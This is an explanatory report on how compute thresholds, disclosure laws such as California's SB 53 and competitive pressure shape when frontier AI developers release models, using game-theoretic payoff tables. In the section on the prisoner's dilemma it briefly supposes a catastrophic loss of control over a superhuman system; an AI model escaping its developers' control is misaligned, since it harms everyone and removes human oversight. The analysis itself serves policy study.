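# How compute caps, disclosure duties and safety rules change when and how competing AI developers release their models

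## What developers decide and which rules constrain them

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Once such a model works, its developer has to decide whether to sell access to it, give it away, hold it back for more testing or keep it for the company's own staff. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Each company watches the others but must usually choose without knowing what they plan.

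Since 2023, governments have written rules for AI developers. Some depend on how much computing power goes into a model, while others require developers to disclose information or meet a degree of safety. The rules mainly change what a release costs, what must happen before it, or what competitors and the public learn. Few set when a developer may release a model.

### The parts of a deployment decision

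A deployment decision is a developer's choice of when, where, to whom and in what form to make a model available, or whether to use it only inside the company. The developer can decide each part separately.

The release date is the most visible of a developer's decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model it had planned to release within days, to run more safety tests. It released the model that August as gpt-oss.

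Developers can limit a model to a few trusted partners, sell access through an interface on their own servers, or offer it to everyone in an application. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a case near the narrow end of this range. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because it could carry out offensive cyber operations. It instead set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million private coalition for cyber-defence. On April 30 the US administration blocked an expansion of the coalition, so developers may not fully control even a narrow release.

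Developers also choose which countries to release a model in. When Meta published its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence did not allow companies or individuals based in the European Union to use them.

Developers also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that are adjusted in training and turn inputs into outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so anyone could download, alter and run the model. A developer can patch or withdraw a model whose weights it keeps closed, but it cannot patch or withdraw copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

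Finally, a company can keep a model to itself. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. A company can still use an unreleased model to write code or help train its successor, and Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using one to make money on the financial markets.

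American state laws define deployment more narrowly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets someone else use, copy or alter it, or build it into other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use nearly the same words. A developer that keeps a model in-house has therefore not deployed it under any of the three laws, and does not have to produce the report they require at deployment. Internal use triggers other, mostly confidential, duties.

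### Compute thresholds and compute caps

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the computation used to train a model is measured in total FLOPs. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. Developers may still exceed it, whereas a compute cap limits how much computation they may use or obtain.

If training a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, a cap of 10^26 prohibits the training, whereas a threshold of 10^26 only requires the developer to publish some documents and allows it to release the model the same day. The figures in the European and American laws on frontier models are all thresholds. US export controls on advanced chips are closer to a cap because they restrict the chips that some foreign developers can obtain.

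Under the three state laws, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the compute threshold by counting only the original run.

### Publishing and reporting

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish or report safety plans, test results, incidents or capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers both to publish information and to report to the state. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before or when it deploys a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal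 use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. Both the incident reports and the internal-use assessments are exempt from requests under the state's public records law.

Legislators deliberately removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this change among the late amendments.

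Whether a report is public or confidential matters for release decisions because competitors can read what a company publishes. If a transparency report shows that a model is strong, or that its tests went badly, a rival can move its own release date. A confidential report reaches only officials and affects competitors only if those officials act on it. All three states also let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish.

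### Standards, tests, approvals and waiting periods

A safety standard is a minimum level of safety that a model must meet, or a test that it must undergo, before release. A required test can block a release only if it has a pass mark. Suppose testing shows that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If the law requires only the test, the developer records the result and may release the model anyway, but if the law also sets a pass mark, the developer must fix the model first.

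Under an approval rule, a public authority must agree to a release before it happens and may have discretion over what counts as safe enough. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass between a model's completion or submission and its release or internal use. It ends on schedule whatever the tests show, unless another rule lets the authority object.

Actual laws mix these forms. California, New York and Illinois set no pass mark of their own, but they fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. In effect, the developer chooses how strict its standard is, and it may change that standard if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement, including ownership and contact details, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This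 requirement resembles licensing, but developers only have to file the paperwork and pay a fee, and the state does not judge the model.

### The rules in force or enacted in late 2026

Six instruments most directly affect the release of frontier models. The state laws define a "large" developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

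| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, European Union | General-purpose models; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation for all; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
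| SB 53, California Legislature | Above 10^26 operations; most duties for large developers only | Published framework and transparency report; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027 |
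| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409, Federal Register | Advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | None; voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None | Signed June 2, 2026 |
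| Interim Measures on generative AI, China | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing with the regulator | Suspension of the service, besides penalties under other laws | August 15, 2023 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations carries the heavier European duties and none of the state ones. The penalties differ by a larger factor. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a European fine of 3 percent comes to $600 million, two hundred times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. A fine of $1 million is small beside the revenue from a successful model, so if the state laws change behaviour, it will probably be more through reputation, later lawsuits or the work of compliance than through the fine. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine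 of $10 million, according to the legislative analysis of the bill.

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 already binds developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois phases its duties in, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the start of yearly audits at January 1, 2028 or later. Illinois requires transparency reports from 2027 but does not require the framework they are supposed to draw on until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois, among the three states, requires independent audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements but does not have to certify that a model is safe.

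Unlike the other rules, the US executive order binds no developer. Under the text published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then offer the government early access. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) puts the agencies' deadline for designing the scheme at August 1, 2026.

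China's measures come closest to requiring approval, because in practice the regulator expects a company to have its filing accepted before it launches a public service. The measures have no compute threshold, and they don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

The American rules in the table may not last. In June, Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

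### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under compute thresholds, whether the law covers a developer depends on its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main claim is that it should depend on the company instead. They do not oppose all regulation of models or uses, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. No research finding ties that figure to catastrophic risk. The proxy works as long as capability rises with training compute. But that same month OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the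 threshold.

It is also hard to define which computation counts toward a threshold. Legislators have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce synthetic training data, or a training run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint. If a developer uses a covered model to find a better design and then trains a small successor with that design, someone must decide whether the same duties apply to the successor. States may decide these questions differently, and developers have an incentive to keep models just under the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities instead of compute would reward developers for not looking for those capabilities.

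Some risks come from a company's practices or its combination of models rather than from any single model. A company may guard an algorithmic secret badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may also own a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge. The risk from each model alone could be tolerable even if the risk from both together is not.

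Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore offer sample language that covers any entity that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They base this approach on the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become risky because of something the firm does. By contrast, American law regulates medicines product by product, and medicines mostly do not change after leaving the factory.

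If a rule's trigger is a model's training computation, a developer can change its duties by building a smaller model or training it differently. A company covered because of its annual spending is covered whichever model it releases, even if it releases none, so that trigger gives it no reason to prefer one model size over another.

A spending trigger could miss a dangerous model built cheaply by a company that spends little. In the findings of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Accountants and lawyers can also argue over what counts as frontier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, and that generalist lawmakers can follow them more easily. This argument is persuasive while five to ten firms do nearly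 all the relevant spending, but less so if capable models become cheap to build. Lawmakers can also combine approaches, as the state laws already do by pairing a compute threshold with a revenue test. The frameworks required by those laws must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

### Games and equilibria

Whatever triggers a rule, its effect on one developer depends partly on how it affects the others. Analysts usually model this with game theory. They list the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions.

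A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Suppose two developers both release in March. If neither would do better by moving to June while the other stays in March, both releasing in March is an equilibrium. Each company might prefer that both wait until June, but neither can bring that about alone. Both releasing in June may also be an equilibrium, and if it is, the definition does not determine which one the companies will reach.

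Different rules change different parts of such a game. A fine lowers the payoff from an action, while a cap or pass mark that the state can enforce removes some actions. Publication changes what a rival knows when it chooses, and a waiting period changes the order and timing of moves.

Models of this kind can show that a conclusion follows from their assumptions and which assumption it depends on. They sometimes show that a rule meant to slow releases would, under plausible conditions, speed them up. They cannot show that real companies have the payoffs the analyst assumed, and researchers, executives and investors within one company may want different things from the same release. An equilibrium also assumes that each player correctly anticipates the others, which is hard for firms to do when the technology and the law are both new. The models' predictions about developers are best treated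 as hypotheses to test against experiments and the record of actual releases.

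## Why competition makes developers release early, and sometimes late

A rule's effect on release dates is the difference between when developers release under it and when they would have released without it. Without a rule, a developer with a finished model weighs the profit from selling it now against the chance that it is unsafe. Competition gives the developer a reason to release sooner, because a rival may take its market while it waits. It also gives the developer a reason to wait, because a rival that releases first may run into trouble, and the developer would then learn something about its own model before releasing it.

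### One developer deciding alone

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice over two periods, starting with a developer that has no rival. The developer can release its model in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide in the second. A safe model earns a profit in every period it is on the market. An unsafe model causes harm as soon as the developer releases it, and the developer pays for part of that harm. The developer then withdraws the model, so the harm lasts one period.

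In the model, tests never fail a safe AI system, but they catch an unsafe one only some of the time. A clean result therefore makes danger less likely without ruling it out, and only release then reveals whether the system is safe.

Suppose a safe model earns its developer 100 per period, an unsafe one costs it 100, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 55 percent. A developer that releases at once loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55 = −10), but learns whether the model is unsafe in time to avoid a loss in the second. A developer that waits avoids the first loss, but if tests catch only 75 percent of unsafe models, it still has a 13.75 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model in the second period, at an expected cost of 13.75. If the two periods count equally, releasing at once is better. If tests catch 90 percent, that expected cost falls to 5.5, which is less than 10,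 so waiting is better.

A developer with poor tests may release a model early to see how it performs in public use. This makes sense for the developer only if it can withdraw the model afterwards, so early release is a much worse way to test a model with open weights, which the developer can't take back once people have downloaded them.

Choi and colleagues also find that the developer's choice is best for society when the developer bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. A developer ignores the benefit to its users beyond what they pay and any harm it does not have to pay for, and at that level of liability the two omissions cancel out. The developer's liability is then L = D/(1 + C), where D is the whole harm and C is the benefit to consumers, with the developer's profit set to 1. If users gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the total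 benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm.

By this standard, full liability is too high. Suppose the total harm in the example is 400 and users gain 300 per period from a safe model. A liability of 100 then gives the developer the right incentive. If the developer had to pay all 400 and its tests caught 75 percent of unsafe models, it would never release the model, even though society would gain on average from an immediate release. The formula is hard to use for a catastrophe, because nobody knows the size of the harm in advance and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

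### Head starts and the fear of missing out

Even if lawmakers set liability correctly, two rivals may release sooner than a single owner of both models would because of first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever releases first.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. Customers are reluctant to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their work. A company with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster, which is more a reason to use the model internally early than to sell it early. The size of all these effects is uncertain. Choi and colleagues cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright's argument that user data helps less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning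 from it.

In the two-developer model, developers that release in the same period split the market, and each takes half the profit or loss. If only one releases in the first period and its model proves safe, that developer keeps more than half the market after the other releases. The risks of the two AI models may also be correlated. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model makes a flaw in the other more likely.

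Each number in the table is one developer's expected profit over both periods. The numbers come from applying the model's formulas to the earlier example, with perfect tests and a correlation of one half.

| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both release | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.4 | Both wait |
| 70% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 22.2 | Both wait, or both release |
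| 90% | 28.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 15.6 | Both release |

In every row, the developers earn more if both wait, because they would learn as much from perfect tests as from a release. But when the first mover keeps 90 percent, each developer earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both release in the first period even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

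In the 70 percent row, each developer will do what it expects its rival to do, so there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release. Choi and colleagues describe the second, worse equilibrium as a race driven by the fear of missing out. It arises because developers that release together split the expected first-period loss, bearing 5 each, whereas one that releases alone bears all 10. The head start is worth 6.5 in this row, enough to justify a loss of 5 but not one of 10.

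The assumption that a rival's release halves the developer's loss is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, because each company then has half as many. But if a single criminal with access to one of the models could cause the whole disaster, a rival's release would not halve the developer's liability, and this kind of race would be harder to start.

Developers are more likely to race when their models' risks are correlated. A head start helps the first mover only if the rival's model is also safe and competes in the second period, which is more likely when the models are alike. If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, the head start is worth 6.1 when the risks are independent and 13.5 when they are perfectly correlated. That increase is enough to replace two possible equilibria with a single one, in which the developers race.

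### Waiting for a rival to go first

Similarity between models can also lead developers to delay release. If two companies' models are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, releasing one reveals whether the other is safe, so each company would prefer the other to release first.

Suppose the chance of danger is 60 percent, tests catch 75 percent of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. By the same formulas, each developer earns 10 if both release in the first period and 6.9 if both wait. If only one releases, it earns 4 and the one that waits earns 16. Each developer earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait. Neither then has a rival's release to learn from, and each earns 6.9 instead of 10.

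For the general case, Choi and colleagues weight the two periods equally and assume that an unsafe model costs its developer as much as a safe one earns in a period. They find that competition leads to premature release when the chance of danger is lower, and to too little early release when it is higher. Above about 73 percent, competition no longer distorts release timing, because nobody would release early even if the companies coordinated.

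The border between the first two regimes depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. At a 55 percent chance of danger, races appear if it keeps more than about 61 percent. At a 60 percent chance, it must keep more than 75 percent, and above a two-thirds chance no share is large enough. Within each regime, the distortion occurs for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation, but not all. The borders also assume that developers settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. Races driven by the fear of missing out can occur even in the regime of too little release.

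These probabilities are high because the assumed liability is low. If an unsafe model cost its developer nine times what a safe one earned, a first-period release would lose money on average at any risk above 10 percent.

Better testing does not steadily reduce either distortion. It makes waiting more profitable, but it also leaves a developer with less to learn from its rival's release. Once a developer can learn more from its own tests than from the rival's experience, it no longer has a reason to wait to see how the rival's release goes, and that release then makes it more eager to release too.

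In this model, "too little" release means less than would maximize the companies' joint profit. But if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, welfare is highest when neither company releases early. A standoff then costs the developers money but benefits everyone else, while a race hurts both groups. For the most dangerous models, the main reason for rules is therefore to prevent early release.

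The model leaves out how much companies spend on making their AI models safe. It assumes that the two companies are identical and that each keeps its test results private.

### Release now or test first

A smaller game is enough to show how rules change these incentives. In this running example, two developers each have a finished model and choose at the same time whether to release it now (R) or test it first (T). The payoffs are invented and represent what each outcome is worth to a developer, minus the losses it expects to bear.

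| Developer's choice | Rival tests first (T) | Rival releases now (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Test first (T) | 6 | 1 |
| Release now (R) | 5 | 3 |

In the coordination version of the game, if the rival tests, the developer gets 6 from testing and 5 from releasing, so it tests. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 from testing and 3 from releasing, so it releases. The rival faces the same payoffs. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to test, and also for both to release, even though each then gets 3 instead of 6.

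If a developer gets 7 instead of 5 by releasing while its rival tests, releasing is better whether the rival tests (7 against 6) or releases (3 against 1). The only equilibrium is for both to release, and both again end up with 3. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one best action whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither took it.

In the earlier table, the 70 percent row ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the coordination version, and the 90 percent row ranks them in the same order as the dilemma version. A larger first-mover advantage alone can therefore turn the coordination version into the dilemma. A developer that is sure its rival will test has no reason to release early in the coordination version, but in the dilemma version it releases early anyway, so a rival's promise to test does not change its choice.

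The running example leaves out what a developer can learn from a rival's release. A developer that tests while the other releases gets the worst payoff, 1, but in the standoff described above, the company that watched did best. The example can therefore explain why developers release too early but not why they might wait too long.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Analysts disagree about which version describes the AI industry. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, reduces the question to one comparison. It models two countries, such as the United States and China, that pursue AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety.

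The country that succeeds first receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller.

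If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a danger cost of 3, the payoffs match those of the coordination version: 6 if both go slowly, 5 for accelerating alone, 1 for being left behind and 3 if both accelerate. With a danger cost of 1, accelerating alone yields 7 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries believe the prize outweighs the danger. Despite their title, they do not claim that it must be one.

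Those who reject the label argue that the danger is large enough that no developer would gain from building alone. Suppose a developer that builds a very powerful system alone either wins a prize W or, with probability p, causes a catastrophe that means a loss of D for everyone, including itself. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building alone is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or p is below W/(W + D). That limit is 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more. On such estimates, and with either ratio, neither would gain from building alone if he were sure that everyone else would stop.

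The argument is sound for someone who weighs the outcomes that way, but not everyone does. An executive who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing in his lifetime may think winning is about as good as catastrophe is bad, which raises the limit to 50 percent. Another may believe the risk is small.

The argument also relies on the assumption that the developer suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else. This is plausible for a loss of control over a superhuman system, but much less so for a model that helps criminals commit fraud or break into companies' computers, where most of the harm falls on others and the developer pays only what it is liable for. The dilemma version therefore probably fits many ordinary releases better, and the coordination version becomes more plausible as models become dangerous enough to ruin their own developers.

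The behaviour of companies does not settle the dispute, because both versions have an equilibrium in which both developers release. Choi and colleagues cite the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Such pressure would exist in either version. Restraint is better evidence, and there are examples of it: OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more tests, and Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. A developer facing the payoffs of the dilemma version would have done neither, so those payoffs cannot describe every release. But these companies may have held back because they had little to lose by it, rather than because they trusted their rivals to do the same.

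Caution could also be stable in a dilemma if the countries face the same choice repeatedly. In a second model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until one succeeds, and each earns something from its progress in the meantime. If each would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, and the race is likely to last many more rounds, continued cooperation can be worth more than one round of advantage. This works only if the interim rewards are higher when both are cautious than when both race. It also fails if the countries know which round will be the last. Both would accelerate in that round because they would have no later cooperation to lose, so they would also accelerate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

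The threat also works only if each side can tell when the other breaks its promise. A company learns of a rival's release the day it happens, but it cannot observe how carefully the rival tested the model.

Abraham and colleagues note that their result could change if the second mover does better by copying the first, if one player can push the danger onto others, or if there are more than two players, as in real races. They also assume that both sides agree on how large the prize and the danger are.

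### The prize, the shared hazard and the number of rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) allows for more than two companies and separates the motives that make them hurry. The companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They do not choose when to release it, and revenue from customers plays no part. The analysis still bears indirectly on release, because a company that finishes sooner faces the release decision sooner, and the company that wins a prize for finishing first usually also sells first.

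The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The prize is commercial leadership, and a head start improves a company's odds of winning it. In the main calibration, a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys what every company has at stake. Delay usually reduces this risk because safety research has more time to accumulate.

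Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. If the companies followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the required reduction would be r, the monthly rate at which they discount later income. For one of N racing companies, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The rate r is multiplied by N because a company counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term reflects the prize it hopes to take from its N − 1 rivals.

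| Case | Hazard reduction needed per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

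These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. He finds that impatience and the neglect of shared hazard could not by themselves explain a race that fast. He does not show that real companies face a contest that strong.

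The importance of the prize also depends on which force is removed first, the contest for the prize or each company's neglect of most of the hazard it adds. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other, since a company that ignores most of the danger will chase even a modest prize hard. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, that average falls to 44 percent, and the neglected hazard matters more than the prize.

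In the table, each company races harder when another rival joins, but this result depends on the assumption that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many companies it has. If each newcomer instead adds its own fixed hazard, the prize gives each company the strongest incentive to race when there are three companies. The incentive weakens as more join, so individual companies may slow down. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still rises with each additional company from one to five. He contrasts this with a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

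Openness would change the race more than the number of companies does. If every company published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance them all. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that in practice companies publish late and leave much out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Choi and colleagues likewise favour public support for open-weight models to reduce first-mover advantage. But a company can't withdraw an unsafe model once its weights are open, and their analysis relies on that option.

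## How uncertainty about rivals and limited reasoning change the prediction

In the coordination version of the running example, a developer does best to test if its rival will test, and to release if its rival will release. But developers are rarely sure what their rivals will do. They also make mistakes, copy one another and think only a limited number of steps ahead. Game theorists have several methods for predicting behaviour under these conditions, and most of these methods predict early release for the payoffs in the example.

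### Uncertainty about danger and uncertainty about rivals

A developer may not know how dangerous its model is or what its rivals will choose. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty strategic uncertainty, and either kind can exist without the other. Two companies could agree on the chance that an untested model causes serious harm, yet each would still have to guess whether the other will test. A company could also learn a rival's launch date from a leak while having little idea whether its own model is safe.

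More testing reduces a developer's uncertainty about its own model but gives it no direct information about its rival's plans. The developer's view of the danger still affects its guess about those plans, since a rival with similar evidence may be equally worried. But a developer that considers the danger high may still release its model if it believes its rival considers the danger low.

### How sure a developer must be

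Suppose a developer believes its rival will test with probability q. If the developer tests, it gets 6 when its rival also tests and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5q + 1. If it releases, it gets 5 when its rival tests and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2q + 3. Testing is therefore better only if q is more than two-thirds. A developer that puts the chance at 60 percent will release, even though it would prefer that both test.

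A developer with no idea what its rival will do might treat testing and releasing as equally likely. Testing then has an expected payoff of 3.5 and releasing 4, so releasing is risk dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines the risk-dominant action, for two players with two actions and two equilibria, as the better action against a rival equally likely to do either. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which both test, which is called payoff dominant. Releasing is still risk dominant because a developer that tests, wrongly expecting its rival to test, gets 1 instead of 3, while one that releases, wrongly expecting its rival to release, gets 5 instead of 6.

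The dilemma version has no such threshold, because releasing is better there at every value of q.

Aversion to financial risk makes early release more attractive. Releasing earns 5 if the rival tests and 3 if it doesn't, while testing earns 6 or 1, so testing is the riskier choice. If a developer values each payoff at its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, it must be about 77 percent sure that its rival will test before it chooses to test too. A board that dislikes commercial risk may therefore push for an earlier release, unless it also gives the danger more weight than the payoffs do.

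With more rivals, a developer must be more confident that each one will test before it chooses to test too. Suppose an early release by any one rival does as much damage to a developer that tests as the single rival's release does in the example. If four rivals decide independently, the developer must think each is about 90 percent likely to test, because the chance that all four test is then 0.9⁴, or roughly the required two-thirds. The figure for each rival could be lower in practice, because rivals that respond to the same news do not decide independently.

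### Small differences in information

When both equilibria are possible, global games can predict which one occurs. In these models, each player has slightly different information about the payoffs, and those small differences can rule out all but one equilibrium.

Suppose a developer that releases without tests bears an extra expected loss d, so it earns 5 − d or 3 − d, depending on what the rival does. If d is above 2, testing is better whatever the rival does. If d is below −1, which makes release more profitable than in the example, releasing without tests is always better. Between these values both equilibria exist, provided that both developers know d exactly and each knows that the other does.

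Now suppose each developer estimates d privately, with a small error. A developer whose estimate is just below 2 thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is higher, the rival will probably prefer to test whatever the developer does. The developer therefore puts the chance that its rival tests at about one-half or more. At that level of danger, it needs almost no assurance that the rival will test, so it tests too. A developer with a slightly lower estimate can reason the same way, and the argument continues downwards. A similar argument for releasing starts just above −1 and continues upwards. The two arguments meet at d = 0.5, where a developer is indifferent if its rival is equally likely to test or release.

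In the running example, d = 0, so both developers release. They would also release at d = 0.4, even though each would get 6 if both tested and only 2.6 if both released, and each knows these payoffs almost exactly. If an incident raised d from 0.4 to 0.6, both developers would test instead. A small change in perceived danger near the cut-off can therefore have a large effect on release dates.

*Playing it Safe* credits the general result to the economists Carlsson and van Damme, who showed in 1993 that vanishingly small errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this kind. Their result does not establish whether the same equilibrium would still be selected if the players' risk aversion changed. In the running example it would, because greater risk aversion only strengthens the case for releasing.

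The theory of global games relies on long chains of reasoning that few people carry out. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) cites an experiment in which participants behaved almost the same with private information as with common information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that differences in private information determine which equilibrium players reach. The paper also shows that the simple cut-off rule can stop being an equilibrium when players share their noisy estimates. The theory therefore explains why early release could be the stable outcome for perfect reasoners, but it doesn't show that real developers reach it this way.

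### Choosing with errors

The economists McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a different approach in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but not always, and each expects the others to do the same. The usual version uses the logit formula, which gives the probability of choosing action a as

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff from that action and the sum covers all the available actions. The precision parameter λ determines how sharply choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 a player chooses at random, and as λ grows, mistakes become rare.

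In the running example, testing is worth 3p − 2 more than releasing when the rival tests with probability p. Both developers are alike, so each must test with the same probability that the other expects:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3p − 2))).

At λ = 1 the solution is about 0.20. With 0.20 on the right-hand side, testing is worth 1.4 less than releasing, and the formula again gives a probability of about 0.20.

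| Precision λ | Chance that a developer tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | Almost 0%, 76% or 98% |

Better reasoning at first makes developers test less. Developers that choose at random test half the time, and those that choose more carefully notice that releasing is the better choice against an unreliable rival. Further solutions appear only when λ is above about 3.1. At λ = 4, one solution has each developer almost always testing, because each can trust the other not to release by mistake. The 76 percent solution is unstable, meaning that any small change in expectations would move the developers away from it. If λ rises gradually from zero, the developers follow the solution that leads to release.

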